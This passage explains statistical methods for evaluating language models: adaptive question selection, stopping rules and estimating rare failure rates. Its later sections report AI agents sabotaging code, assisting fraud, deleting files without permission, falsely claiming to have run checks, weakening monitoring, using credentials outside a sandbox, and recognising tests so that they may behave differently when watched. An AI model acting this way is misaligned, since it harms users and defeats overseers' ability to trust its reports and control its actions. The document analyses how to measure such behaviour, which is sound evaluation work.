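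The table compares estimates from 500 draws, with repeats allowed and the predictions held fixed. The familiar model performs as predicted. The unfamiliar one gets 90% of the first group right, 60% of the second and 50% of the third, for a true score of 76%. Each cell gives the average estimate, followed by its standard error (in percentage points) in brackets.

| Questions and estimate | Familiar model (true score 68%) | Unfamiliar model (true score 76%) |
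|---|---|---|
| No questions, predictions alone | 68% (0) | 68% (0) |
| Uniform, plain average | 68% (2.1) | 76% (1.9) |
| Uniform, corrected predictions | 68% (1.3) | 76% (1.9) |
| Favouring doubtful questions, plain average | 64% (2.1) | 73% (2.0) |
| Favouring doubtful questions, corrected predictions with weights | 68% (1.2) | 76% (2.0) |

For the familiar model, nearly all the gain comes from using the predictions in the estimate, and little comes from choosing the questions. For the unfamiliar model, the weights keep the estimate unbiased, but the evaluator would have done slightly better with a plain random sample.

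### Factorized Active Querying

Wu and colleagues call their full method Factorized Active Querying (FAQ). Before choosing each question, FAQ scores all the questions in two ways. The first score is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$, and the second measures how much the answer would reduce the uncertainty about $u$ that affects the overall benchmark score. FAQ can give the second score more weight at first and then phase it out. It mixes the resulting probabilities with uniform sampling, usually at a weight of 5%, so every question keeps a minimum chance of being asked.

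After $n$ questions from a benchmark of $N$, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[\bar p_t+\frac{1}{N\,q_t(I_t)}\bigl(z_{I_t}-\hat p_{I_t}\bigr)\right],$$

where $\bar p_t$ is the average prediction over all $N$ questions just before step $t$, $I_t$ is the question asked at that step, $q_t(I_t)$ is its propensity, and $z_{I_t}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The predictions at each step use only earlier answers. The second term corrects the predicted score, as in AIPW. The estimate is exactly unbiased however bad the factor model is. The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors either way is valid in large samples if the number of questions is fixed in advance and the average variance settles.

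To test FAQ, the researchers sorted about 4,400 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard by release date. They used the older half as records and the newer half as test cases, with 100 runs per model. One benchmark was MMLU-Pro, with 12,032 questions, and the other combined five datasets, with 9,574 questions. With complete records, FAQ was as precise as uniform sampling with four to five times as many questions. On MMLU-Pro, FAQ with 1,500 questions gave an interval as narrow as uniform sampling with 7,515. Coverage was close to 95%, falling short by less than one percentage point at the smallest budgets.

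The comparison with uniform sampling somewhat overstates FAQ's advantage. In the paper's version of uniform sampling, the number of questions asked varies by chance, which adds noise, as it did with the preference pairs. For a model that gets 30% right, a plain average over exactly 1,500 random questions would have 30% less variance than that version, and a fivefold gain would shrink to about 3.5-fold. FAQ's advantage over the strongest alternative, which the researchers picked after seeing the test results, was 1.8- to 2.4-fold.

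FAQ also tunes its settings on held-out models, which requires extra queries. An evaluator who tests hundreds of model variants can spread those queries across them, but someone testing one model can't. The gain also depends on how complete the records are. When only 0.1% of the table was filled in, FAQ had a small advantage at most budgets and none at the two largest. In a test on a science benchmark with no records at all, the researchers used question lists from MMLU-Pro questions with similar wording, and the gain over uniform sampling was at most 1.32-fold.

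### When a new model fails on different questions

New models' scores are often harder to predict than tests on a random split of old models suggest. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) used older models to choose a few benchmarks and predict scores on the rest. On HELM Lite, every selection method predicted newer models less accurately than randomly chosen ones. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which also predicted whole-benchmark scores, found that testing a new model on a small initial set of benchmarks helped more than adding data from more old models.

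With weights, bad predictions widen the interval without moving its centre. Wu and colleagues checked this for each test model at a budget of 7.5% of the questions. Coverage did not vary systematically with a model's release date or accuracy, even though the question lists came only from older models.

The protection is weaker if the surprising failures are on questions that the method almost never asks. Suppose a new model fails 200 MMLU-Pro questions that it was predicted to answer correctly with near certainty, so each is drawn with only 5% of the probability it would have under uniform sampling. These failures lower the true score by 1.7 points. In 29% of runs, 1,500 draws would include none of the 200, and the estimate would be about 1.7 points too high. For a model that scores about 30%, a fivefold gain means an interval of only about 1.2 points either way, so in most of these runs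 the interval would exclude the true score. Raising the floor to 25% of the uniform probability would reduce the chance of drawing none of the 200 to 0.2%.

Having records from only a few models can also lead to a poor choice of fixed question subset. *Random Is Almost Enough* (2026) proposes BestRand, a near-random way to choose the subset. BestRand did best when records were available from only a few earlier models, and was comparable to the strongest alternatives when they were available from hundreds or thousands of models.

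### Adaptive tests based on item response theory

Educational testers have long adapted exams to the student, using item response theory (IRT). A common version gives each test-taker an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, which measures how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones:

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta-b_j)}} .$$

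If every $a_j$ is 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model with questions as the opponents. The Fisher information from a question is $a_j^2\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted chance of a correct answer, so among questions with the same discrimination, the most informative is one the model has an even chance of answering correctly.

*Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) describes a typical adaptive test. Every model first answers the same ten questions, and its answers give an initial estimate of its ability. The software then repeatedly asks the most informative remaining question and updates the estimate after each answer. Different models therefore get different questions, and only the fitted difficulties put their scores on the same scale.

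*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) reviews several uses of IRT for language models. The adaptive method ATLAS reportedly needs substantially fewer questions without losing precision in the ability estimates. Metabench fits IRT models to the records of more than 5,000 language models and uses the fitted models to pick informative questions from six benchmarks. IRT can also help find questions that are ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct.

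If the IRT model is correct, the evaluator can ignore how the software chose the questions, for the same reason that a correct Bradley–Terry model needs no weights. If the model is wrong, the ability estimate can converge to the wrong value. In the earlier example, suppose every discrimination is 1 and the difficulties match the predictions for the familiar model. The unfamiliar model gets 60% of the middle group right, and those questions remain the most informative, so the software keeps choosing them. The fitted ability then implies success rates of 97% on the easy group and 7% on the hard group, but the true rates are 90% and 50%.

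The implied full score is 71%. After 500 questions, its standard error under the IRT model is only 0.7 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 70% to 73% and excludes the true score of 76%. Asking more questions of the same kind would narrow the interval without moving it towards 76%. Weighting can't correct the estimate afterwards, because the software always picked the most informative question and the hard ones had no chance of being selected.

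Tests of these methods don't always check for this error. *Latency-Response Theory Model* compares each early ability estimate with the estimate from all the questions under the same fitted model. This measures how quickly the estimate settles, but not whether the implied score matches the tested model's real accuracy. An evaluator could use IRT's predictions without relying on them being correct by substituting them for the factor model's predictions in FAQ's formula.

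### CELEUS and drawing without replacement

FAQ may ask the same question twice. When Wu and colleagues barred repeats but kept the same formulas, coverage fell substantially at moderate and large budgets. Removing a question raises the chance of drawing each of the others, so $q_t$ is no longer the true propensity. The correction also leaves out the questions already asked, although the predicted score still includes them.

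CELEUS, the method of Zhou and colleagues, handles this properly. It counts the questions already asked at their actual results and estimates only the rest. In terms of correct answers, the estimate from step $t$ alone is

$$\hat S_t=\frac1N\left[\sum_{j\ \text{asked}}z_j+\sum_{j\ \text{not yet asked}}\hat p_j+\frac{z_{I_t}-\hat p_{I_t}}{q_t(I_t)}\right],$$

where $q_t$ is now the actual probability among the remaining questions.

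For example, suppose a model has answered 70 of its first 100 questions correctly on a benchmark of 1,000, and its predicted success rates on the other 900 add up to 600. The next question has a predicted success rate of 60% and a 1/450 probability of being chosen, twice what it would be under uniform sampling. If the model answers correctly, $\hat S_t$ is $0.67+0.4\times0.45=0.85$. If it answers incorrectly, $\hat S_t$ is $0.67-0.6\times0.45=0.40$. A single value is very noisy, but given the questions and answers so far, its expected value over all possible next questions is exactly the model's score on the full benchmark.

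That property lets CELEUS bet on the $\hat S_t$ values for and against every possible score, as in the confidence sequences for leaderboards. The resulting e-processes (running measures of evidence) give intervals that are valid no matter when the evaluator stops.

Unlike FAQ, CELEUS in its main experiments first runs the new model on every question and bases its predictions on the spread of the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers. A smaller model with seven or eight billion parameters also answers the questions. CELEUS favours questions on which the new model is confident but the smaller one disagrees, or the new model is unsure but they agree. Each remaining question keeps at least 40% of the chance it would have under uniform sampling. This reduces the need for human labels or expensive judging, but the new model must still answer every question.

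The published interval also covers the model's accuracy on the population from which the benchmark's questions came. CELEUS splits the 5% error probability equally between the benchmark score and the gap between the benchmark and that population. With 1,000 questions, the gap adds 4.7 points to each side of the interval, even if the model answers every question. The full interval cannot be as narrow as five points unless the benchmark has at least about 3,500 questions, so an evaluator with a small benchmark should estimate only the benchmark score.

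Zhou and colleagues tested CELEUS on sentiment (SST-2), general knowledge (MMLU) and news topics (AG News), stopping when the interval's total width narrowed to five points. The table gives the median number of labels used. The middle column gives results for CELEUS's interval with uniform sampling and no predictions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Standard e-process, uniform | CELEUS interval, uniform, no predictions | Full CELEUS |
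|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU | 115,700 | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| AG News | 127,600 | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

Full CELEUS used 54% to 62% fewer labels than the standard method. A version without predictions or unequal sampling achieved between 62% and 82% of that saving. Avoiding repeats can't explain much of this version's saving, because these runs covered less than 7% of each pool. The way CELEUS sets its bets probably explains much of it. Predictions and unequal sampling together saved a further 18% to 37%.

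Even CELEUS needs many more labels than a random sample whose size is fixed in advance, because it lets the evaluator stop at any time. With a fixed random sample of 1,537 questions, an ordinary 95% interval is at most about five percentage points wide, whatever the success rate.

### When uniform sampling beats adaptive querying

In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar combine the factor model's predictions with confidence sequences. At each step, their growth-oriented rule chooses probabilities that should quickly build evidence against both ends of the current interval. They test two ways of measuring that evidence:

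- The betting method feeds FAQ's one-step estimate into a bet against each possible score.
- The likelihood-ratio method asks how much more probable the answer was under the predictions than under the closest set of probabilities that averages to the score being tested.

In theory, the likelihood-ratio method builds evidence fastest if the predictions are exactly right. To test whether choosing the questions helps, Hsu and Shekhar first gave both methods the true success probabilities for 500 simulated questions. The betting method still did much worse with growth-oriented sampling than with uniform sampling.

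The stake is limited because the gambler must never be able to lose more money than they have. If a question has 5% of its uniform probability, its correction is multiplied by 20, so one surprising answer could wipe out a large stake. For a candidate score of 50%, the largest safe stake is 0.67 under uniform sampling and 0.05 when probabilities can fall to 5% of uniform. This limit applies at every step, including those with ordinary questions.

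Consider the familiar model in the earlier example, whose true score is 68%. A gambler needs roughly 850 questions to rule out a score of 65.5% under uniform sampling, and about 2,700 when favouring doubtful questions with a stake limit based on a 5% floor. The evaluator could safely relax the limit in that example, because no question has less than 79% of its uniform probability, but a rule that concentrates more heavily does reach the floor. FAQ doesn't have this limit because its interval depends on the typical size of the corrections and not on the worst possible one, but this also makes its guarantee approximate. Wu and colleagues calculated that one standard inequality for guaranteed intervals would give a margin of 157 percentage points either way with 1,200 questions, which is too wide to be useful.

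Adaptive querying also helps little when all the questions are about equally uncertain, or when the new model differs from those in the records. Hsu and Shekhar simulated five kinds of new model, with average success rates from 16% to 94%, using records whose average was 26%. No sampling rule was best for all five, but betting with uniform sampling was competitive in each case. Both the betting and likelihood-ratio methods slowed down when the new model differed more from the old ones. The likelihood-ratio method slowed down more because wrong predictions directly reduce its evidence. In the betting method, they mainly add noise, since the correction prevents bias.

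Uniform sampling in these tests still uses the old models' records, because predictions based on them enter the bets. The finding is therefore a reason to be cautious about choosing questions adaptively, but not about using the records. The experiments were also small, with only 16 runs for each kind of new model, and the software checks candidate scores on a grid, which doesn't fully preserve the theoretical guarantee. For a first evaluation of an unusual model, uniformly sampled questions with corrected predictions seem safer.

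### When to stop asking

Evaluators often stop collecting results once the confidence interval is narrow enough. Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, recommends this for software engineering tasks, where repeated runs of the same model give different results. The evaluator sets a minimum number of runs, a target width and a token limit, then recalculates an ordinary confidence interval after each additional run. The default is a Wilson interval for pass-or-fail results and a t-interval or bootstrap interval for other measures.

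Ortin applied the rule to HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with a minimum of 30 complete runs and a target width of one percentage point. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite needed only the minimum number of runs and averaged 93.4%. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B varied more from run to run and needed 67 runs, averaging 82.4%. The intervals cover random variation on these 164 problems, not performance on new ones.

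Stopping once the interval is narrow enough is less dangerous than stopping at a favourable result, because the rule depends on the apparent spread and not on which model is ahead. Yuan Shih Chow and Herbert Robbins proved in 1965 that, for independent observations, coverage approaches its stated level as the target width shrinks. With a wide target, though, an evaluation may stop because its first results were unusually consistent by chance. A program that passes 95% of the time has a 17% chance of passing all of its first 35 runs. The Wilson interval would then run from 90% to 100%, just under ten points wide, so an evaluator with a ten-point target would stop and report a 100% success rate. That interval would still contain the true rate, but a bootstrap interval would have zero width and exclude it.

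The risk is greater when the evaluator also adapts the analysis. *Cer-Eval* (2025) groups similar questions and uses the groups to direct its sampling. According to Zhou and colleagues, its guarantee covers fixed groups, but the practical version keeps redrawing the groups based on the results. In a simulation they designed to expose this problem, Cer-Eval's 95% intervals missed the target 16.1% of the time when it stopped at a width of five points, compared with 2.1% for CELEUS.

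Stopping when a comparison looks settled is riskier. As in the clinical trials, checking repeatedly with an ordinary test produces too many false winners and tends to exaggerate winning margins. If the evaluator instead stops when a probability model shows little remaining uncertainty, the error rate depends on whether that probability model is correct.

| Stop when | Errors the rule allows |
|---|---|
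| The planned budget runs out | An ordinary 95% interval misses about 5% of the time |
| An ordinary interval reaches a target width | More misses after early results that look too consistent, and some bias in the average |
| An ordinary test shows a winner | Too many false winners and exaggerated gaps |
| An anytime-valid interval reaches a target width | At most 5% misses at any stopping time, but the average may still be biased |

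In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each and a budget for 1,100 of the 4,400 runs. Before seeing any results, they choose one random run for every task and a second for 220 random tasks. If the paired runs rarely disagree, the skipped runs probably wouldn't change the score much, so the interval can be narrower. In 15 of 16 tests on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, these intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform sampling, with a median reduction of 31%. They also prove that when all runs of each task agree, choosing later runs based on earlier results can't improve the worst-case width by more than a constant factor.

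## Estimating how often a model misbehaves after a targeted search

Evaluators can safely favour certain questions on a benchmark because they have the full list and set each question's probability themselves. People who search a model for misbehaviour usually have no list of everything users might ask and no record of how likely they were to try each prompt. What their results support depends on whether they want to know if a model ever misbehaves in a certain way or how often it does so in a stated kind of use.

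One example is enough to show that a failure exists, no matter how many scenarios researchers tried before finding it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which leading models, working as autonomous agents, sabotaged code or assisted fraud.

Searching near earlier failures helps a tester find more examples, but it makes the observed failure rate a poor estimate of how often the model fails in normal use. Suppose a model fails half the time on one kind of case, which makes up 2% of its uses, and never fails elsewhere. Its true failure rate is 1%. If a tester finds the first failure on the 100th random trial and spends the next 100 trials on cases of the same kind, the tester will see about 51 failures in 200 trials, or about 25%.

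Collections of incidents have a similar problem. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, includes 24 incidents found in public documents. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. The difference probably reflects how much detail each company publishes more than how often its models misbehave.

### Stopping at a failure

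Random trials can also bias the estimate if the tester decides when to stop based on the results. Suppose the failure rate is 1%, and a tester samples uses of the model at random until the first failure, on trial $n$, then reports $1/n$. The average report is 4.7%, according to Shin and colleagues' formula for stopping at the first success (here, the first failure). The average is too high because nearly one tester in ten sees a failure within ten trials and reports at least 10%, whereas a late failure can lower the report by at most one percentage point.

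A tester who instead stops at the $k$th failure, with $k$ at least 2, can report $(k-1)/(n-1)$, which is exactly unbiased. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane published this estimate in 1945. The last trial is always a failure, so the formula leaves it out and counts the $k-1$ failures in the other $n-1$ trials. To check it, multiply the estimate by the probability of stopping at trial $n$ when the true rate is $p$:

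$$\frac{k-1}{n-1}\binom{n-1}{k-1}p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}=p\times\binom{n-2}{k-2}p^{k-1}(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

The factor after $p$ is the probability that the $(k-1)$th failure occurs on trial $n-1$. These probabilities sum to 1 over all $n$, so the expected estimate is $p$.

| Stop at failure number | Average number of trials | Average of $k/n$ | Average of $(k-1)/(n-1)$ | Standard deviation of $(k-1)/(n-1)$ |
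|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.7% | no use | no use |
| 2 | 200 | 1.9% | 1% | 1.9 points |
| 5 | 500 | 1.25% | 1% | 0.6 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.1% | 1% | 0.35 points |

After two failures, the unbiased estimate is of little use because its standard deviation is nearly twice the failure rate, but it is usable after ten.

### Three hundred clean trials

Often a tester finds no failures. If a model fails in 1% of uses, the chance that it passes 300 random trials is $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9%. After 300 clean trials, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, the upper limit after $n$ clean trials is roughly $3/n$, so a limit of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials.

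The calculation multiplies 0.99 by itself 300 times because each random trial has a 1% chance of hitting a failure. When a tester chooses the prompt, that chance is unknown. In the earlier example, where all the failures fall in 2% of uses, a tester could choose 300 prompts from the other 98% and never see a failure.

The upper limit on the failure rate still holds for typical prompts if the model fails at least as often on the prompts testers chose. Testers may expect this because they chose the hardest prompts they could think of, but the test is meant to find out where the model fails, so they can't assume they already know.

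Restarting the count also invalidates the calculation. A developer might fix something after each failure, restart the count, and stop after 300 trials in a row without a failure. Even if the fixes do nothing and the failure rate stays at 1%, the developer will reach that goal after about 1,900 trials on average.

### Weighting a search for rare failures

If random testing would take too long, importance sampling can turn a targeted search into an estimate of frequency. Let $u(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ in the stated use and $s(x)$ its probability in the search. The estimate is

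$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{u(x_i)}{s(x_i)}\,y_i ,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the model fails on trial $i$ and 0 otherwise. This is inverse propensity weighting applied to inputs.

Suppose very long sessions make up 0.1% of use and the model fails in half of them. A tester runs 1,000 trials, half of them very long sessions. Each failure has a weight of $0.001/0.5=0.002$. About 250 failures give an estimated failure rate of 0.05%, with a 95% interval from 0.045% to 0.055%. Plain random sampling would need about 670,000 trials for the same precision.

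As with reused preference labels, the estimate requires overlap, meaning the search must have some chance of sampling every input on which the model might fail in use. If the model also fails in 40% of sessions in a language the tester left out, and those sessions make up 0.5% of use, the true failure rate is 0.25%, five times the estimate. The interval does not shift or widen, because the tester computes it from the trials that were run, and none were in that language.

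Drawing the other 500 trials at random from all use would satisfy the condition, but the estimate could still be far too low. On average, one of those trials would be a failure in the missing language, and with a weight of 2 it would raise the estimate by 0.2 percentage points. In 37% of such tests, no such failure would occur, and the tester would again report about 0.05% with a narrow interval.

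### Very rare outputs in small models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) was an early attempt to measure how well such estimates work. It used three tiny language models with one, two and four layers. A model "failed" when its top choice for the next token was one particular token, which is harmless. Wu and Hilton defined eight input distributions in which each token was drawn independently, so the probability of any input was known.

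For each model and distribution, they picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They obtained the true values from about 4.3 billion random inputs, and then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. (Even the true values are rough at the low end, since an event with a probability of one in a billion turns up only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.)

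One study compared two forms of importance sampling with two methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations. The better extrapolation method splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling did best, the recombination method came next, and the simpler extrapolation method barely beat guessing the same number every time.

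Importance sampling returns zero unless it finds at least one input that triggers the failure. Wu and Hilton dealt with the zeros by adjusting each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. They found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest targets.

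Parulekar and Liu's alternative breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If an activation has a 10% chance of passing each of six successive thresholds, given that it passed the one before, the chance of passing all six is one in a million, and a tester can estimate each step from a moderate sample. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, this method did better than recombination on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, recombination could do better because its estimates tend to be too high. The new method also depends on a fitted description of typical activations, so any error in that description affects its estimates.

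Both studies used single-token outputs from models far smaller than current ones. Their more general lesson is that testers need to record how likely their search was to produce each prompt. Wu and Hilton point out that any search for failures can serve as importance sampling if the tester can compute the ratio $u(x)/s(x)$. A person who writes prompts by hand and follows up whatever looks promising cannot compute this ratio, because they don't know $s(x)$, the probability that their search would produce a given prompt.

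### Forecasting from the worst queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) extrapolates from a small random sample instead of searching. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so each query has an elicitation probability, which is the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query may have a small elicitation probability even if its first hundred answers are fine, and small probabilities add up over many queries. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63%.

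Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the study of maxima, suggests that for large $n$

$$-\log Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-c},$$

where the constants $C$ and $c$ come from a line fitted to the ten worst queries in the sample. For example, suppose one query in 100 exceeds a probability of $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 exceeds $10^{-4}$. A tenfold increase in queries has cut the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. The forecast for one query in 10,000 is then about 0.2%, and for one in 100,000 about 1.7%.

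In a test of the forecasts, a model wrote up to 100,000 queries seeking dangerous information on each of 19 topics. Each forecast used a sample of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some misses were much larger, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries.

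Most of these tests used the probability of one specific text, which software can compute exactly. In a smaller test, the researchers estimated elicitation probabilities by generating 100 or more answers to each of 10,000 queries. The average error was a factor of only about 1.5, and the method correctly predicted three times in four whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. But selecting the highest estimates favors those that are too high by chance. If every query had a true probability of 1%, the highest of 10,000 estimates would usually be 6% or 7% with 100 answers per query.

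The approach assumes that later queries come from the same source as the sample. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their behaviour, and the largest deployment they simulated was at most a few thousand times the size of the sample. They also explain that an optimised search can't replace a forecast, because it may find failures too rare to occur in practice, or search in the wrong place and miss common ones.

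### An audit by betting

Some audits can't have a fixed sampling plan, because an expert decides what to try next after seeing each answer. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind CELEUS, study such audits in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*. They say these audits can't establish an average failure rate, because the auditor deliberately looks for hard cases, so they test two other hypotheses.

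The "model's null" is the hypothesis that the model reaches a target accuracy in every group of cases that makes up at least a certain share of use (5% in the experiments). To bet against it, the auditor repeatedly chooses a group, draws a random case from it and checks whether the model succeeds. Suppose the target is 80% and the auditor bets that the true figure is 50%. Each failure then multiplies the auditor's wealth by $0.5/0.2=2.5$ and each success by $0.5/0.8=0.625$. If the model succeeds 80% of the time, the average multiplier is 1, so by Ville's inequality the auditor can declare a failing group when the wealth reaches 20, however they chose the groups. If the success rate is really 50%, reaching 20 takes roughly 15 cases.

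The guarantee requires a random draw from the chosen group. If an auditor picks one prompt they already know will fail, they have not sampled from a group that makes up 5% of use.

The "auditor's null" is the hypothesis that the auditor's strategy will have settled on failing groups within a set budget of cases. Rejecting it means the model has passed this audit. Zhou and colleagues prove that no anytime-valid test can usefully reject the null before the budget is spent, because a strategy that has found nothing so far may still find something. Passing shows that the model is sound in general only if the strategy would eventually find any failing group.

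The first test of the method used GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with simulated failures concentrated in chemistry. With prior knowledge of where the failures were, an auditor needed only 15 to 25 cases. An adaptive auditor that had to learn their location from the results needed more, but did much better than two auditors with fixed plans, which often passed a model that had a failing group. No method reported a failing group when there was none.

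The second test used a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators on 88% of 2,268 items, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The target was 83%. The adaptive auditor learned to sample the least accurate categories most often, with a correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor sampled it.

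A successful bet gives only a weak lower bound on the overall failure rate. If a group makes up at least 5% of use and the system fails on more than 17% of that use, the overall failure rate is above $0.05\times0.17$, or 0.85%. The actual rate of disagreement was 12%.

A betting test can assess the average if the software records how it chose each case. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) applies such a test to the weighted estimate from active statistical inference, computed from one label at a time. The tester can then check whether the true average exceeds a limit, and can change the sampling probabilities after every result.

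### Arena's 90,000 agent sessions

In October, Arena (2026) introduced an Alignment Index that compares 27 models across 90,000 real sessions in which people gave work to AI agents. It covers failures such as acting without authorisation and falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the best, but even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that they hadn't.

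The sessions come from people who use Arena's Agent Mode. Arena (2026) reports 128,244 sessions in one week. Writing code was the largest category at 17.5% of tasks, followed by research, planning, and work with images and video, at a little over 10% each. A company whose staff mostly debug code would have a different mix of tasks. Suppose a model failed in 3% of coding tasks and 0.5% of others. Its overall failure rate would be about 1.2% on Arena, where writing and debugging code together make up 26% of tasks, and 2.5% at a company where they make up 80%.

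The index uses fewer sessions than Arena collected in that one week. By late November, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) alone drew on 1,064,228 sessions. To generalise from the 90,000 sessions to Agent Mode as a whole, an outsider would need to know how they were selected. A random sample would allow this. If long sessions or sessions with complaints were more likely to be included, the estimated failure rates would be too high, unless Arena recorded the selection probabilities and used them to reweight the sessions.

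Comparisons between models are more reliable. Arena's agent leaderboards assign a model to each session at random, weight the results by the assignment probabilities, and give recent sessions more weight. If the Alignment Index does the same, differences between models aren't due to differences in their users. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found that agents weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of real coding sessions and seriously oversold their work in 1.8%, but it warns against comparing models because each had a different, non-random set of sessions.

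Estimated failure rates can be imprecise even with random assignment. If 90,000 sessions were divided equally, each model would get about 3,300. An estimated failure rate of 1% would then have a margin of error of about 0.34 percentage points either way, and a failure that happens once in 1,000 sessions would appear about three times.

When failures are rare, mistakes by the human or LLM judging the sessions can matter more than sampling error. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of sessions, and an LLM judge catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. The measured rate is 1.8%, and over half of the flagged sessions are false alarms. Scores also depend on how failures are defined. When Arena changed how it detects and scores command-line errors in October, partly by adding an LLM judge, many models' scores on that measure shifted. Publishing human checks of a random sample of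 both flagged and unflagged sessions would let outsiders correct for the judge's errors.

### The 3.1% figure for Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of test scenarios. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model. The rate was 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's report *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

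This rate describes scenarios designed so that the model could leave the sandbox. Estimating a rate for ordinary use would also require knowing how often users' tasks offer similar opportunities. If one session in 1,000 offered one, and the model behaved as it did in the test, it would cross such a boundary in about 0.003% of sessions.

Anthropic reported that monitoring of the earlier Mythos 5.1 in use found certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. That is less than a 300th of the 3.1% found in testing, but the two figures don't conflict. They concern different models and actions, the 3.1% is a share of scenarios rather than completions, and monitoring counts only the actions it detects.

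| Figure | What it averages over | What an outsider would need in order to generalise it |
|---|---|---|
| Arena's Alignment Index | 90,000 Agent Mode sessions | How the sessions were selected, results by task and date, the judge's error rates |
| 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 | Scenarios in a weakened sandbox | How the scenarios were written and selected, results for each one, how often use resembles them |
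| Under 0.01% for Mythos 5.1 | Monitored completions | Which completions were monitored, what share of failures the monitor catches |

How the scenarios were selected affects the comparison with older models. Suppose a developer runs many scenarios once, keeps those in which the old model failed, and tests a new model on them. If both models fail at random in 10% of runs, the old model's failure rate on the retained results is 100% and the new model's is about 10%, even though the new model is no better. A fair comparison would use scenarios chosen without regard to either model's results, or run both models again on the retained scenarios.

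The number of distinct scenarios matters more than the number of runs. If a model fails in 3% of 2,000 independent runs, the margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points either way. But if those runs are 20 repeats each of 100 scenarios, and three scenarios fail every time, the failure rate on new scenarios has to be estimated from three failures in 100, which gives an interval from 0.6% to 8.5%. Distinguishing a 3.1% rate from a 3.3% rate would take about 60,000 independent scenarios per model, while 100 would be enough to make the fall from 39% convincing.

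### When a model recognises a test

Even with a perfect sampling record, estimating misbehavior from tests requires assuming that a model responds to an input the same way in a test as in real use. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found no sabotage of safety research in tests of models including Claude Opus 4.5. But when prompted, the models could reliably distinguish such tests from harmless data from real use. Models have since shown this recognition more openly. The institute reported in its December 2026 article *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

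A model's ability to recognise tests could affect its misbehaviour rate a great deal or not at all. In an extreme case, a model recognises 96% of scenarios as tests and never misbehaves in those, so an overall rate of 3.1% means that it misbehaves in 78% of the scenarios it treats as real. If recognition has no effect, the rate in those scenarios is also 3.1%. Because both cases give the same overall rate, it would help to report the rate separately for recognised and unrecognised scenarios. However, the two groups may also differ in other ways, and a model may recognise a test without saying so.

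When test inputs always contain clues that give the test away and real inputs never do, the two distributions don't overlap, so importance weights can't correct for the difference. Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution broad enough to give every possible real input some chance, however small, and then estimating the probability of a catastrophic action. That would require estimates of very small probabilities to work for whole sequences of actions, which neither Wu and Hilton nor Parulekar and Liu tried in their experiments.

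Sessions from real users, such as Arena's, largely avoid this problem because the tasks are real. But serious failures may be too rare to appear in them, or may go unnoticed. A developer can bring test scenarios closer to real use by building them from a random sample of real sessions and changing only what the test requires. The developer then knows what population the scenarios started from, and the model has fewer clues that it is being tested.
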